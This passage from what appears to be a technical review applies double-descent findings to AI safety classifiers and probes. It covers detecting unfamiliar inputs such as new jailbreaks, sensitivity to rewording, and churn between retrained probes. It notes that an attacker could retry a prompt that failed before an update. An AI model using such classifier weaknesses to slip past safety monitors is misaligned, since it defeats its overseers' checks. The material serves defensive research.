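An out-of-distribution input is unlike the training data, as a new style of jailbreak might be. If a system could recognise such inputs, it could refuse them or send them to a stronger classifier. Reward models also receive unfamiliar inputs, because the language model they are used to train keeps changing its responses. These inputs contribute to over-optimisation.

*Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues, 2024; revised November 2025) examines whether detection of unfamiliar inputs is worst at the threshold. It uses methods that compute a familiarity score from a trained classifier. The simplest uses the classifier's highest class probability as the score, assuming the classifier will be less confident about unfamiliar inputs. AUROC here is the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar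 one.

Their theory covers a linear classifier fitted by least squares to Gaussian data. They define a risk that is low when the classifier is confident on familiar inputs and gives unfamiliar ones a probability near 0.5. According to their theorem, this risk lies between two constant multiples of an expression almost identical to Belkin and colleagues' regression formula. The risk is therefore infinite when the number of weights equals the number of examples or differs from it by one.

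The lower bound cannot be correct as stated. The risk is the sum of two average squared differences between probabilities, so it cannot exceed 2. The proof derives the bound from inputs for which every feature the model uses is exactly zero, and such inputs have probability zero under a Gaussian distribution. A peak is therefore still possible, but the proof does not establish it.

The simulation gives better support. It trains a classifier on 1,000 synthetic examples modelled on two classes of CIFAR-10 images, using between 2 and 10,000 random features. At 1,000 features, the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs falls to about 0.5, because the classifier gives extreme probabilities to familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. Detection is already getting worse at 500 features and has not fully recovered at 5,000.

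The main experiments use convolutional networks, ResNets and two kinds of vision transformer, ViT and Swin. The researchers train each type at many widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, five times per width, and test how well it detects unfamiliar images from seven other datasets. For methods that use the network's output scores, as width increases, detection improves, gets worse near the threshold and then improves again in every type of network. Detection follows a similar pattern for hybrid methods, which also use the network's internal features, and in ResNets of fixed width as the researchers add layers.

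The researchers plot the dip, but their table gives only the best narrow network's and the widest network's AUROC for detecting scene photographs from the SUN collection. NECO is a hybrid method that measures how much of an input's internal representation lies in the directions the network uses for its known classes.

| Network | Highest probability, narrow | Highest probability, widest | NECO, narrow | NECO, widest |
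|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Swin | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| ViT | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

As with test error, the second improvement does not always exceed the first, and accuracy is a poor predictor of when it will. NECO detects unfamiliar scenes better with the widest ViT than with the best narrow one, even though the widest is about 11% less accurate. Ben Ammar and colleagues find that a better predictor is how tightly the network groups the internal representations of each class. Widening the convolutional network did not tighten these groups, and it is the only network in the table that never improves.

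When the training labels are clean, the dip disappears, and accuracy and detection both level off near the threshold. The dip is also absent for some methods that use only internal features. One of these, the Mahalanobis score, measures how far an input lies from the training examples of each class. In wide convolutional networks, its AUROC is usually near or below 0.5. The researchers argue that this happens because a network can fit a mislabelled image only by placing it among images of the wrong class, which spreads out every class. The transformers never fully fitted their labels, and the Mahalanobis score does show double descent in them on most of the test collections.

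All of this evidence comes from images and synthetic data, and the task differs from a safety classifier's. An image classifier should reject an unfamiliar photograph because it belongs to none of the ten classes, whereas a safety classifier should label a new jailbreak as harmful, which is one of its two classes. Detecting unfamiliar inputs well would help only if the system treated unfamiliar requests as suspicious, which would also inconvenience people whose requests are unusual but harmless.

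### Input sensitivity

A safety classifier should give the same verdict when a user rewords a request without changing its meaning. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* measures a related property of image networks, which it calls sharpness: how quickly the loss L changes as the input moves away from a training example. The basic measure is

J = average over training examples of ‖∂L(x, y)/∂x‖,

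the length of the loss gradient with respect to the input x. The researchers also measure curvature, and they repeat both measurements on slightly degraded copies of each image to cover the region around it.

On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, sharpness peaks near the width where training error reaches zero, then falls quickly in wider networks. The peak is higher around mislabelled images. A peak also appears on CIFAR-100 without added noise, and in ResNets trained with common techniques such as data augmentation.

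Linear regression has a similar peak, which we can calculate. A small change δ in the input changes the prediction by β̂·δ, so the typical effect of a random change is proportional to the length of the weight vector β̂. In the earlier example with 100 weights, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the typical length is 0.9 with 50 examples, 5.1 with 102 and 1.1 with 200. The same small change moves the prediction between four and five times as much with 102 examples as with 200. Rewording a prompt changes a probe's input activations, so an unpenalised least-squares probe near its threshold could be unusually sensitive to wording. Penalising large weights directly reduces this sensitivity.

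A smooth classifier can still be wrong. Wide networks also have low sharpness around mislabelled images, so they predict the wrong label throughout the surrounding region. In one experiment, researchers gave wrong labels to 80% of the images in 20 of CIFAR-100's classes. Test error showed double descent on the other 80 classes but not on the corrupted ones. If annotators consistently mislabel one kind of request, a larger guard model might give the same wrong answer however the user words it.

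Sharpness also measures the average effect of random changes, whereas an attacker searches for the most damaging one. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* notes that random changes are unlikely to hit the directions an attacker would find, and cites work showing that model size alone does not guarantee robustness. The closest evidence on attacks is the peak that Nakkiran and colleagues found in adversarially trained image networks.

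There is some evidence from text. In transformers of different sizes trained to translate from English to French or from German to English, sharpness at the training sentences followed double descent along with the test error on both tasks.

This does not show how often rewording a prompt would change a safety verdict. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but replacing a word changes the input in a jump, and a paraphrase may replace nearly every word. A classifier also has to respond to some small edits, such as those that separate the two examples in each of Wu and Wei's minimal pairs. To test sensitivity in text, researchers would need to reword prompts without changing their meaning and count how many verdicts change at each classifier size.

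### Agreement between retrainings

Training the same classifier twice can produce models that give different predictions for the same input, which researchers call churn. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (Sarwate, 2023) lists several causes of this variation, including random starting weights, the order of the training examples, the choice of training sample and parallel computation. Average accuracy can hide churn because retrained copies of a model can be equally accurate on average but differ greatly on individual examples (*Anti-Distillation*, 2020).

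A logistic probe with an L2 penalty has only one best set of weights, so if training converges, the result depends on the training sample but not on the starting weights or the order of examples. In linear regression, the variation in weights between training samples is largest at p = n.

To see how this affects misses, suppose a team trains two probes on each of two layers, using a separate sample of labels for each probe. It sets each probe's cut-off to flag 5% of harmless requests, and each probe then misses 20% of harmful ones. As in earlier examples, harmful and harmless activations each form a round Gaussian cloud.

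On the first layer, the clouds' centres are about 2.5 standard deviations apart, and each probe has enough labels to find almost the best possible weights, so the 20% miss rate comes from the overlap between the clouds. On the second layer, the centres are four standard deviations apart, and an ideal probe would miss only 1%. But each of these probes fits 3,584 weights to about 6,400 labels using squared loss and no penalty, which puts it close enough to the threshold for variance to cause most of the misses. On requests of the same class, the two probes' scores have a correlation of only 0.39.

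| Per 1,000 harmful requests | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Both probes catch it | 800 | 675 |
| Only one catches it | 0 | 250 |
| Both miss it | 200 | 75 |

If the team replaces one second-layer probe with the other, the miss rate stays at 20%, but 125 of the 800 requests that the old probe caught now get through. An attacker whose prompt failed before the update could try it again afterwards. The harmless users affected also change, because each probe flags 50 of every 1,000 harmless requests but only 9 are flagged by both.

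These figures assume that the team resets the cut-off for each probe. Suppose it keeps the old cut-off and the new probe's weight vector is twice as long. False alarms on the second layer then rise from 5% to 7.4%, and misses fall from 20% to 15%. The team might think the new probe is better at catching harmful requests, when it is only flagging more requests of every kind.

Disagreement also shows how much a team could gain by reducing variance. Averaging the two second-layer probes' scores and resetting the cut-off lowers the miss rate from 20% to 9%, and training one probe on both samples lowers it to 5%. Neither step helps on the first layer. This agrees with Nakkiran and colleagues' earlier finding that voting among networks helps most near the threshold.

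Image networks show the predicted pattern. When ResNets train on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, narrow networks and wide networks each agree well from one run to the next, but agreement drops sharply at the threshold. This happens whether the runs differ in their starting weights or in their training images. With clean labels, agreement still drops slightly, although test error has no peak.

For text safety classifiers, the evidence is indirect. Wu and Wei's miss rates at fixed false-alarm rates are averages, which can stay the same even if the classifier misses different requests. A team can measure disagreement on its own traffic without new labels by training several probes on different samples and counting how often they disagree. *Anti-Distillation* warns that differences between two copies of a model can grow over time when each copy's decisions determine which data it receives next.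 This could happen to a safety classifier if a team labelled only the conversations it flagged and then retrained it on them.
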